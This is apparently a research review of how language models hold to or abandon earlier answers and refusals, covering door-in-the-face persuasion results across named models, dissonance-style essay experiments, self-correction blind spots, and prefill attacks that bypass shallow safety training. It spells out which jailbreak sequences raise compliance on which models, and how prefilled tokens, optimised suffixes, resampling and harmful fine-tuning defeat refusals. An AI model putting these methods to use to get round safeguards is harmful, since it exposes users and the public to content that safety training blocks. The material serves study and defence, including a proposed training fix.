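| Model | Direct request | After a harmless question | After a refused larger request | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | 6.9 |
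| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | 0.82 |

The technique increased compliance in four models, reduced it in three and made no significant difference in GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash. The sharpest contrast was between Claude Opus 5, whose compliance rose from 29.3% on direct requests to 65.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. On 29 of the 60 requests, Opus 5 became more likely to comply while Gemini 3.1 Pro became less likely. Both became more likely to comply on only two requests, and less likely on none.

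An effect this large, in either direction, is far from the human average. Jordan concludes that the direction depends on the company and the model family, since it doesn't follow the models' size or age. But the effect in Haiku 4.5 ran opposite to that in the other four Anthropic models, so the company can't fully explain the direction. Nine models are too few to determine what else affects it.

The technique may have backfired on some models because they noticed it. People who recognise the technique trust the requester less, and a model could have learned the same reaction. None of the 5,400 replies to a smaller request mentioned any persuasion tactic, so there is no sign of this, but a model could have noticed the technique without mentioning it.

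Part of Opus 5's increase isn't really a door-in-the-face effect. Its first reply was a plain refusal in only 57.5% of the conversations. Many of the other replies gave part of the ranking, and a hand check of 15 first replies found four that gave all of it. Opus 5 granted the smaller request 42.3% of the time after a plain refusal and at least 97% of the time after these other replies, where the pattern is closer to a foot-in-the-door effect.

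The 13-point gap between that 42.3% and the 29.3% for direct requests understates the gain, because the requests whose larger version drew a plain refusal were also ones that Opus 5 tended to refuse when asked directly. Comparing each request with itself, Jordan found a gain of 33.7 points after plain refusals, or 27.0 points when requests that drew more of them get more weight. Sorting conversations by what the model did can introduce biases, but the effect on Opus 5 seems real, if somewhat smaller than the headline figure.

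### Any earlier turn, or this one

Compliance fell on all nine models after the harmless question, by 17.8 percentage points when pooled. The drop was statistically significant on seven models. On the other two, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, compliance was already close to zero and had little room to fall.

On GPT-5 mini, asking the harmless question first cut compliance with the target request from 46.0% to 11.5%, whereas the easier request in Meincke and colleagues' commitment condition raised compliance by about 33 percentage points on the same version of the model. But the harmless question asked for facts, such as what services advertising agencies offer, while the target asked for an unflattering opinion, so the first wasn't a smaller version of the second. One plausible explanation is that a sober factual answer sets a tone that a one-line accusation would break. The model would then be staying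 consistent with its manner of answering rather than with a willingness to help.

The drop also seems specific to requests for opinions. Jordan ran the same comparison on requests from public refusal benchmarks, where asking a harmless question first made no difference or slightly raised compliance. So an earlier turn doesn't by itself make models more cautious.

The unrelated refusal comes closest to a pure test of whether one refusal leads to another. In this condition, the model refused a large request about one topic, such as airlines, before the user asked for an opinion on another, such as advertising agencies. Compliance fell significantly on five models, by 11.8 to 30.5 points. It fell most on Haiku 4.5, from 30.8% to 0.3%. (These rates differ slightly from those in the table, apparently because they come from a separate batch of conversations.) Compliance did not clearly change on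 Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and it rose on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, by 16.8 and 10.7 points.

Refusing therefore makes further refusal more likely on most of these models, as simple consistency predicts, but less likely on two. Perhaps the extreme first request made the next one look reasonable by comparison. If so, about two fifths of the door-in-the-face gain on those two models does not come from the user backing down.

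Backing down did matter, since all nine models complied with the target more often after refusing a larger version of it than after refusing something unrelated. The difference ranged from 0.7 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22.8 on Sonnet 5 and was significant on seven models. The first replies can't explain it, because Jordan used the same 60 large requests in both conditions and changed only which target followed. Even Haiku 4.5, on which the technique backfired, complied 12.3 points more often when the refused request was on the same subject as the target.

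The experiment did not include a harmless question on an unrelated subject. The harmless question, which the model answered, was on the target's subject, while the unrelated request was refused. It is therefore unclear how much of the fall after an unrelated refusal is due to the refusal and how much to the change of subject.

Weaker evidence from other kinds of conversation also suggests that refusals persist. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) had an automated attacker hold five-turn conversations with six older models. The attacker got an unsafe answer in 54.7% of all conversations. Among the 29% of conversations that opened with a refusal, it succeeded in only 6.64%, which implies that it succeeded in about three quarters of the rest.

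Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the requests rather than from the refusals. If a model refuses a question at once, it would probably keep refusing it anyway. The scoring also widens the gap, because an unsafe first answer counted as a success, so a conversation that opened with a refusal had one fewer chance to succeed.

Some models also stick to their refusals much more than others. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools over many steps, measures how often a model that first refuses an unsafe request later carries it out. The rate was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, 47% for Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Haiku 4.5's rate is surprising because a single unrelated refusal almost eliminated its compliance in the other experiment, though that experiment tested a single new request rather than continued pressure to do the refused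 thing. These rates don't show whether refusing made a model more or less likely to give in, because they include no comparison with the same request made without an earlier refusal.

### What the refusal ruled out

Jordan suggests that a model continues the policy it stated when it refused, so whether it grants a smaller request depends on how much the refusal ruled out. If a model declines to rank every advertising agency on the grounds that no objective ranking exists, it can still name one agency as a matter of opinion without contradicting itself. But if it declines to write a long fake review because fake reviews deceive people, it has ruled out a short one as well.

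If this is right, the door-in-the-face effect isn't evidence against consistency pressure. The model grants the smaller request because doing so is compatible with its earlier refusal, and refuses again when granting it would contradict that refusal. But this explains only why the model is more willing after a related refusal than after an unrelated one. It doesn't explain why an unrelated refusal makes Opus 5 more willing and Haiku 4.5 less willing, and attributing that difference to the model family doesn't explain it either.

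The main support comes from requests in the public collections. Jordan kept those that a given model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, which left 399 model-request pairs across six models. Most of the refused requests in these collections were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send. A smaller version is usually still the kind of thing the model has just refused to provide, so the explanation predicts no gain.

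No model gained significantly. Opus 5 lost 13.3 points on these requests after gaining 36.5 on the opinion requests, but the loss is uncertain. It is based on 30 requests with one conversation each per condition, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 33.3 points to a gain of 6.7. The results are firmer for the two Gemini models in conversations where they had refused the larger request. In those conversations, compliance was 16.0 points below the direct rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28.0 points below it for Gemini 3 Flash.

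Another analysis sorted requests by what a full answer would provide, using labels assigned without knowledge of the results. A refused larger request raised compliance by 20.5 points when the target request was only for a view or an explanation, and lowered it by 11.7 points when the target request was for something usable. Each request again had only one conversation per condition. When Jordan pooled all 39 pairs from the public collections that clearly asked for a view or an explanation, the gain was 6.4 points and could easily have been chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for a difference between the two kinds of request than for any gain outside the 60 opinion requests.

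Jordan took 265 requests for usable content that a model had sometimes refused, and had each one rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models received each rewritten request four times, with no earlier messages. They never refused 263 of the 265. Judging by how often the models had refused the originals, about 29 would have gone through without a refusal if the rewriting had made no difference.

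This shows convincingly that what a request asks for affects whether a model refuses it. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of an earlier refusal, because these conversations didn't contain one. Even a model with no tendency toward consistency would be more willing to explain how fake reviews fool people than to write one. No control changed the wording while still asking for usable content, so milder phrasing could account for some of the improvement.

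The reasons models gave for refusing also fit the explanation, but only loosely. Two AI agents classified refusals of the 60 opinion requests and agreed that 53 were objections about knowledge, such as "I would be guessing". A single agent classified 20 refusals from the public collections, all as objections to the act itself. Jordan had predicted that, on Opus 5, the technique would work on requests refused for lack of knowledge and fail on those refused because of the act itself. The 60 opinion requests couldn't test this because there were none that both agents classified as refused because of the act itself.

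The agents also read what the models wrote when asked the small question directly, but the explanation concerns what they wrote when refusing the large one. A model that won't name one agency because it would be guessing has the same reason to decline after refusing to rank them all. The explanation works only if the first refusal is about the extra demands, such as calling the ranking objective or insulting people who disagree. The larger requests were practically designed to draw that objection, and with a more ordinary large request the model might object to the whole subject.

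A rival explanation, based on information rather than commitment, is that the first exchange changes what the second request means, whether or not the model refused anything. After a demand for an objective ranking of every agency, a request for one pick "in your opinion" shows that the user will settle for a casual answer. Without that earlier demand, the same question might sound like a serious accusation against a named company. The information explanation would also account for why a related refusal works better than an unrelated one.

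Offers of help could have separated the two. A model often ends a refusal by offering to do something else, and when that offer covers the smaller request, it is close to a promise. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its refusals of the larger opinion requests with an offer, against 66.2% for Haiku 4.5. In the public-collection requests, the odds of success were 5.3 times as high when the offer matched the smaller request. But the association nearly disappeared once Jordan controlled for the kind of content requested and whether the model had really refused the larger request. When a matching offer preceded a request for usable content, the outcome changed in only five cases, each time for the worse. Five cases are weak evidence, but the outcomes should have been better if the offers had committed the models to helping.

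These results come mainly from one family of model-written English questions, which Jordan kept only if Opus 5 had refused them at least once in four tries. This selection didn't create the gain on Opus 5, because the baseline was measured again afterwards, but it means the questions are borderline for that model in particular. The technique might have a quite different effect on questions chosen to be borderline for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models also ran at their default settings, so there is no way to tell whether reasoning before the answer strengthened or weakened the effect.

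Jordan inferred the mechanism from what the models did, without looking inside them or altering what they had said. As a next experiment, the paper proposes writing a refusal for the model and placing it in the transcript with and without an offer, keeping everything else fixed. Attributing the same refusal to someone else would then show whether it matters that the model appears to have made it.

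## Whether a model holds to an answer because it is its own

The most direct way to test the commitment explanation is to credit the same words to a different speaker. The explanation predicts that the words will then have less influence. A related test varies how much choice the model had, since in Bem's theory an act reveals little about a person who had to do it. Researchers have tried both, but with opinions, trivia and arithmetic instead of harmful requests. The results therefore can't show how often an attack would succeed, but they are easier to interpret because refusal training doesn't affect them.

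### Writing an essay, then giving an opinion

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o's stated opinion of Vladimir Putin would change after it wrote an essay about him. They asked for about 600 words arguing that he was a good leader or a bad one, or, as a control, an essay about the normal distribution. They then announced an unrelated task and had GPT-4o rate Putin on seven-point scales for his overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. They told it to disregard the essay and answer from its broad knowledge of Putin and the world. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no rating could influence another.

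In an experiment with 150 conversations, the ratings moved in the direction of the essay. The researchers measured the size of the shift with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two groups' average ratings, and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. The ratings after positive and negative essays differed by a $d$ of 3.8, far more than such experiments find in people. In rating points, the gaps were 1.5 on overall leadership and two on the effect on Russia, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025).

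Those are big shifts on a seven-point scale, but $d$ exaggerates them compared with shifts in people, because $s$ here reflects only the small variation in one model's answers between conversations. In a human experiment, $s$ reflects how much people disagree with one another.

The more important experiment used 900 conversations and varied whether GPT-4o appeared to have a choice. In half, Lehr and colleagues told the model it could freely choose what kind of essay to write, and for the Putin essays they added that they already had a few on one side and needed more on the other. In the other half, they insisted on a particular essay. The ratings below are in standard deviations from the overall average.

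| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| On the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between "for" and "against" | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| The same gap as Cohen's $d$ | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The gap was about a third wider when GPT-4o was given an apparent choice than when it was only following orders. Lehr and colleagues accept that the gap without choice, which was three quarters the size of the larger one, may come from what they call a context window effect, in which praise earlier in a conversation makes more praise likely. This is the same as the continuation explanation. Their case for something like human consistency therefore depends on the increase that came with apparent choice.

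One mundane explanation is that GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when it had a choice and was then swayed by them. To check, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin for clarity, positivity and similar qualities. The essays differed slightly between conditions, but controlling for these differences left the choice effect almost unchanged.

Most of the twelve pilot studies supported the main results, but a few, particularly those with weaker wording, didn't clearly show an effect of choice. In one pilot, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership at 2.88 after a compulsory negative essay and 2.10 after a chosen one. Choice made no significant difference after a positive essay (5.24 compulsory, 5.14 chosen). The gap between ratings after positive and negative essays was 29% larger with choice, but Cohen's $d$ was 80% larger (7.9 rather than 4.4) because the ratings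 also varied less.

The wording of the prompts also allows other explanations. The prompts without a choice contained the words "must" and "I insist", so they differed in tone as well as in choice. They also left a record in the conversation that the essay was written to order. Any reader would treat such an essay as weaker evidence of its writer's opinion than one the writer had chosen to write. GPT-4o may have given the ratings that such a reader would expect from the essay's writer. This would be an information effect, close to Bem's view that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour.

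Deference to the user is a less likely cause. A user who insists on a positive essay about Putin seems at least as fond of him as one who needs a few more positive essays for a study. If deference were the cause, the insistent prompts should have produced at least as large a shift, but they produced a smaller one.

### The same experiment on people

Lehr and colleagues borrowed their design from induced compliance, the standard kind of dissonance experiment, in which people argue for something they don't believe. In the classic 1959 version, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a very dull task had been enjoyable. The students paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20, who had a better justification for lying.

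Later experiments often varied choice instead of payment. According to *When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024), the theory predicts that people given a lot of choice about writing against their own opinion should feel more dissonance, and so change their attitude more, than people given little choice.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024) tested that prediction on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Some participants seemed to have a choice about writing an essay against their own opinion, some had little choice, and the rest wrote a neutral essay. The essays against their own opinion argued for a rise in tuition fees, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Students who argued for the rise ended up more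 favourable to it than those who wrote the neutral essay, but whether they'd had a choice made no significant difference.

This complicates the comparison with GPT-4o. Lehr and colleagues consider its sensitivity to choice the most humanlike part of its behaviour, but a very large experiment on people failed to find that sensitivity. The experiment did replicate a shift toward whatever position people had just argued for. That shift doesn't require dissonance, since thinking up arguments for higher fees might persuade some students that they are reasonable.

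GPT-4o may therefore behave more like the people described in psychology textbooks than like actual people. Its training data presumably included many accounts of the choice effect, most of them written before the replication, and many stories in which characters stand by what they freely chose. This is speculation, but it would explain how GPT-4o could show an effect that thousands of students did not.

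### An essay from somebody else

The commitment explanation also implies that an essay should influence a model more if the model wrote it. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the smaller experiment on Putin using essays either written by the model, as before, or supplied by the user in a message. The ratings followed the essay's slant in both cases. This held in the chat interface, through the API, and when the researchers put the whole exchange into a single block of text with speaker labels.

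A model evidently doesn't need to have written an essay to be influenced by it, but the effect could still be larger when the model is the author. An essay from the user might also influence the model for a different reason, since a user who pastes in 600 words of praise may seem to want agreement. Cummins and colleagues repeated the experiment in which every prompt offered a choice, so their results don't explain why choice mattered.

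They also object that "context window effect" can't be an alternative explanation to consistency, just as "brain effect" couldn't be one in a person, because every effect of a conversation on a model works through its context window, the text it can take into account. This is right, but the explanations still differ over which features of the text matter, and an experimenter can change those features one at a time.

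In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) denied that they had anthropomorphised GPT-4o. They had written only that it mimics human dissonance. They also presented new data that they think invalidate the evidence against them. The two sides disagree less about what happened in the original experiments than about what to call it.

### A first answer, shown or hidden

Opinions about politicians have no correct value, so it is hard to say how much a model should stick to one, but this is easier to judge with factual questions. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then gave the models made-up advice, which they attributed to another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and asked for a final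 answer. The advice could agree with the first answer, contradict it or be blank.

The researchers also varied whether the model could see its first answer. They left the answer in the model's earlier turn in half of the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the rest.

The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which was asked 2,000 questions in each of 36 combinations of conditions. The table shows the share of final answers that differed from the model's first answer. The figure of about 12% is calculated from the published averages.

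| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Blank | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreeing | near 0% | 0% |
| All three | 32.5% | 13.1% |

With the first answer hidden, a "change of mind" only means that the model answered differently the second time. The 12% therefore measures how unstable its answers already were. Showing the model its own answer eliminated this instability and more than halved the effect of contrary advice. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on people, who tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it.

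The bias also affected the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. When the advice was blank and the first answer was hidden, the model's confidence was almost exactly where it should have been. Showing the answer made it 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the answer contained no new evidence about the city. The model had produced it from the same question, using the same knowledge.

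In a follow-up experiment, the researchers told the model that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. The final answer now differed from the first 33.2% of the time when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. That difference isn't significant, so the bias practically disappeared.

This result comes closest so far to isolating the effect of commitment. If models simply produced text that fits what precedes it, a visible answer should still have had some influence when attributed to another model. The result is even harder to explain by the information the answer provides, because another model's answer is a second opinion and should count for more than a repetition of the model's own.

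The wording of the prompt may still have contributed. In the main experiment, the prompt referred to "your original answer" and told the model it could change it if it wanted to, which makes keeping the answer the default. There isn't the same default when the answer comes from another model. The test also used trivia questions with short answers, and the model had given no reasons that it might have found convincing on rereading.

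Two other experiments rule out simpler explanations. The first tested whether the model was copying the visible answer without looking at the question again. The researchers asked which of two numbers was even, a question the model always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible. The second tested whether the model trusts anything written in the conversation over what it remembers from training. The bias was about as strong when the cities were fictitious and the conversation contained all their latitudes. In that version, the model changed 17.2% of visible answers and 33.2% of hidden ones.

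GPT-4o and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, also showed the bias, although the researchers could afford to test o1-preview on only 150 questions per condition. Sticking to an earlier answer is easier to defend for a reasoning model, because the answer sums up a chain of thought that may no longer be in the transcript. It can therefore carry information that the model would otherwise have to work out again.

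### Too much weight on contrary advice

The same experiments found a tendency in the opposite direction. Suppose the model gives its first answer a probability $p$ of being right, and an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees. On a question with two options, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the first answer is right:

$$p' = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

If $p$ is 0.8 and $a$ is 0.7, this comes to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. The model should become less confident but keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

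When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it switched far more readily than Bayes' rule would justify. An adviser with a stated accuracy of 50% is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should have had no effect. Yet the model followed it more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. For advisers with stated accuracies of 60% and 70%, the thresholds were 0.92 and 0.96. On average, contrary advice changed the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while agreeing advice changed it by close to the right amount.

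Even when the first answer was visible, contrary advice still had about twice the effect it should have had, after the researchers subtracted the boost in confidence from seeing that answer. The boost and the overreaction to advice partly cancelled out. After contrary advice, confidence in the first answer was 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible.

Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models too deferential. They don't think this is ordinary sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because a sycophantic model should also overrate advice that agrees with it. Whatever the cause, disagreement can outweigh consistency pressure in these models. A single message of disagreement from a supposed second model overturned 39% of visible answers. This may partly explain why results on earlier refusals vary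 so much. A user who asks again after a refusal is also pushing against the model's earlier answer, and models could differ in how they weigh that push against what they said before.

### The same mistake from two speakers

Kumaran and colleagues gave the model a new turn to reconsider. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests models without that extra turn. It places the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished turn, and measures how often the model still reaches the right answer. In a simple case, the question is what one plus one equals, and the mistake is the statement that the answer is 3.

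The test uses 286 trivial questions of this sort, 1,313 school maths problems with an error inserted into the working, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had really made. Tsui ran it on 14 open models without reasoning. These are the average shares of correct final answers:

| Task | Mistake in the user's message | Mistake in the model's turn | Mistake in the model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
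|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui summarises the gap as a "blind spot", the proportion of accuracy that a model loses when the mistake is in its own turn:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the mistake in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the mistake in the user's message}}$$

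For the school maths problems, the averages give a blind spot of 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79%. The mean across all models and tasks was 64.5%. A lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the models usually gave the right answer when the user made the mistake. Two commercial models also had blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Moving a mistake from one speaker to the other also changes its position in the conversation, so the results don't establish that models are attached to their own mistakes. After a user's message, the model has to write something, and a wrong answer in that message is an obvious thing to address. But after "The answer is 3." in the model's own turn, the reply already looks complete, and the model is most likely to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the position, and so limits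 the claim to "conversational role".

Adding the word "Wait" removed 89.3% of the blind spot on average, although the mistake was still in the model's turn. This suggests that position matters a great deal. On the trivial questions, models did slightly better with "Wait" than when the user had made the mistake. If they had been strongly committed to their wrong answers, one word probably wouldn't have been enough. The continuation explanation easily accounts for the effect, because a second thought usually follows "wait" in ordinary writing.

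However, the model also appears to have said "Wait", which begins to express doubt. Correcting the mistake is consistent with that doubt, so consistency with the most recent word may have outweighed consistency with the sentence before it.

In Kumaran and colleagues' even-number test, the model corrected 74.5% of the wrong answers attributed to it, more than the 49.9% average on Tsui's trivial questions. The models and questions differ, but a new turn and an explicit invitation to reconsider should help if much of the blind spot comes from position.

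Tsui also looked for the difference inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A model represents text internally as lists of numbers called activations. Tsui calculated the average difference between the activations for mistakes in the model's turn and for the same mistakes in the user's message. Subtracting a multiple of this average from the activations, without changing the text, made the models treat their own mistakes somewhat more like a user's. Llama's accuracy on school maths rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, compared with 65.2% when the mistake was in the user's message. A random change of the same size to the activations had no effect.

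This shows that how the model represents the speaker's role affects whether it corrects a mistake. The result still doesn't separate authorship from position, because the averaged difference contains both. At the highest strength, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new model turn before correcting itself, as if the user had just finished speaking. Adding "Wait" hardly changed the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

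The 64.5% is also not the share of their own errors that models overlook in practice. Tsui took real mistakes that models had made and failed to correct, and showed each model its own mistakes as if they came from the user. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, and some of those could have been lucky second attempts. Models probably lack the knowledge to correct most of their real mistakes, whoever appears to have made them.

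### How reasoning models did

Reasoning models had small, and sometimes negative, blind spots in Tsui's test. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning traces, solved 91.6% of the school maths problems when the mistake was in its own turn and 88.9% when it was in the user's message. The 8B version was an exception, with a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions, though it had almost none on the harder problems.

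Alibaba's Qwen3 models make the clearest comparison, because the same model can run with reasoning on or off. These are their average scores when the mistake was in the model's turn:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, with "Wait" added | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.4% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

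Meincke and colleagues' experiments on persuasion lacked a comparison of this kind. Here, reasoning makes a very large difference, but so does adding a single word. Much of the benefit may therefore come from rechecking earlier text, which reasoning models have learned to do and other models mostly haven't. Reasoning might not weaken consistency pressure on a harmful request, because a model can check the answer to a sum but has no calculation to repeat when deciding whether to grant a second request.

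Tsui traces the habit to training data. In five widely used datasets for ordinary chat models, the typical example contained no words that often signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". The typical example contained 30 such words in one dataset of reasoning traces and 170 in another. Reasoning traces are much longer, which explains part of this difference, but chat models are clearly trained on few examples in which the speaker stops and admits a mistake.

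The effect of additional training supports this account. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, over 98% of them unrelated to maths, and the model's blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Most of this came from the model getting better at correcting its own mistakes. On the trivial questions, accuracy when the mistake was in the model's own turn rose from 13.6% to 61.9%. A small part came from the model getting worse at correcting mistakes in the user's message, where accuracy fell from 79.7% to 67.8%.

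### A self, or a habit of speakers

Lehr and colleagues argue that choice can only matter if there is an agent who chooses, at least as a point of reference. They conclude that GPT-4o has developed a functional analogue of the human sense of self, but say this implies neither consciousness nor free will. On this reading, "self" need only mean that the model tracks which words the transcript attributes to it and treats them differently from anyone else's.

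A model could hold to an answer because it is its own without treating itself as a special case. If it had only learned from human writing that speakers usually stand by their own words, especially words they volunteered, it would keep its own answers and drop another model's, as Gemma did. It would also give more weight to an essay it chose to write than to one it was required to write. The commitment explanation would still fit such a model, because the earlier text would matter because of who appears to have written it.

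Tsui's results favour this modest reading, since training on a few thousand examples about other subjects removed most of a model's apparent attachment to its mistakes. That isn't decisive, because a model could also learn a sense of self that further training changes. The distinction makes little difference to anyone trying to manipulate a model, since the models in Tsui's main test failed to correct mistakes they had not made themselves.

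One experiment could separate the two possibilities by having a model continue a dialogue between two fictional characters, one of whom has answered a question and now hears contrary advice. If the model makes that character stick to the answer about as firmly as it sticks to its own, it has learned a general habit of speakers. If it sticks to its own answer noticeably more firmly, that habit wouldn't be enough to explain the difference.

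## Answers whose first words are already written

In Tsui's experiment, models often left a wrong sum uncorrected when it was in their own half-finished answer. An attacker can also get around safety training by putting text there. In the simplest prefill attack, the attacker sends a harmful request together with a prefill that agrees to it. The attacker needs control over the text the model receives, which anyone who runs a model on their own computer has, but doesn't need to persuade the model or have an earlier conversation with it.

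### Safety training a few tokens deep

The standard explanation comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which argued that safety training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. A model would therefore almost always refuse a harmful request when it started its own answer, but would behave much as it had before the training if someone else wrote the first few words.

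As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose the first token of an answer begins either an agreement or a refusal. If it begins an agreement, the next token either continues it or switches to a refusal.

| | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| The first token agrees | 70% | 1% |
| The next token carries on, if the first agreed | 90% | 85% |
| Harmful answer, nothing prefilled | 63% | 0.85% |
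| Harmful answer, agreeing token prefilled | 90% | 85% |

The training reduces harmful answers from 63% to under 1% in an ordinary test, mostly by making the model less likely to begin with an agreeing token. It hardly changes what the model writes after such a token, so an attacker who supplies one bypasses most of the training's effect.

To see whether real models were like this, Qi and colleagues compared models before and after safety training, one token at a time. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ:

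$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{after}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{after}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{before}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of a harmful answer before position $k$, and the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. In the invented example, the divergence falls from 1.14 at the first token to 0.01 at the second.

The researchers calculated this divergence for two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, on 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. In both models, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Some of the divergence is probably unrelated to safety, because the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot also changes its manner and format.

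Qi and colleagues also explain why training would have this result. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. When a model learns from ratings of its own answers, it soon starts refusing from the first word. After that it rarely produces a harmful opening, so the ratings rarely penalise what would follow one. Tsui gives a similar explanation for uncorrected mistakes.

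The researchers then tested the attack by placing the first few tokens of the harmful answers in the model's turn. The safety-trained Llama model had answered none of the 330 requests when asked directly. With five tokens prefilled, it gave harmful answers to 42.1%. The rate rose to 51.5% with ten tokens, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty.

Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, and doubling the prefill from twenty to forty added almost nothing. This fits the idea that safety training has little effect after the opening. If the model had become more committed with every harmful sentence, the rate of harmful answers should have kept rising. But "much as before" is too strong for this model. Even with a forty-token prefill, it gave fewer harmful answers than the version without safety training gave to direct requests (68.6%), so some of the training must have affected more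 than the opening.

An attacker can exploit this weakness without writing the opening. Some attacks add text to the request that has been optimised to make the model more likely to start by agreeing. Others sample many answers under varied settings until one doesn't start with a refusal. Varied sampling got harmful answers to 54.9% of the requests.

Experiments on fine-tuning, or further training, also suggest that an answer's safety depends largely on its first few words. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful answers to direct requests rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The training changed the model's token probabilities most at the start of the answer. When the researchers strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens and only weakly penalised changes to later ones, the full attack raised the rate to 4.6%, compared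 with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning.

### Training on answers that start badly

Qi and colleagues proposed training the model on the kind of answer that its earlier training had lacked. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse straight away. The other half, the response began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the model learned to refuse from there, often mid-sentence. The researchers also mixed in ordinary requests, paired with the model's original answers, to keep it useful.

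The table shows the share of harmful requests that the Llama model answered under each attack, before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens prefilled | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens prefilled | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

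The divergence from the untrained model also became much larger at later tokens, as the training's designers intended. The training made the Llama model only slightly less useful. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday requests fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

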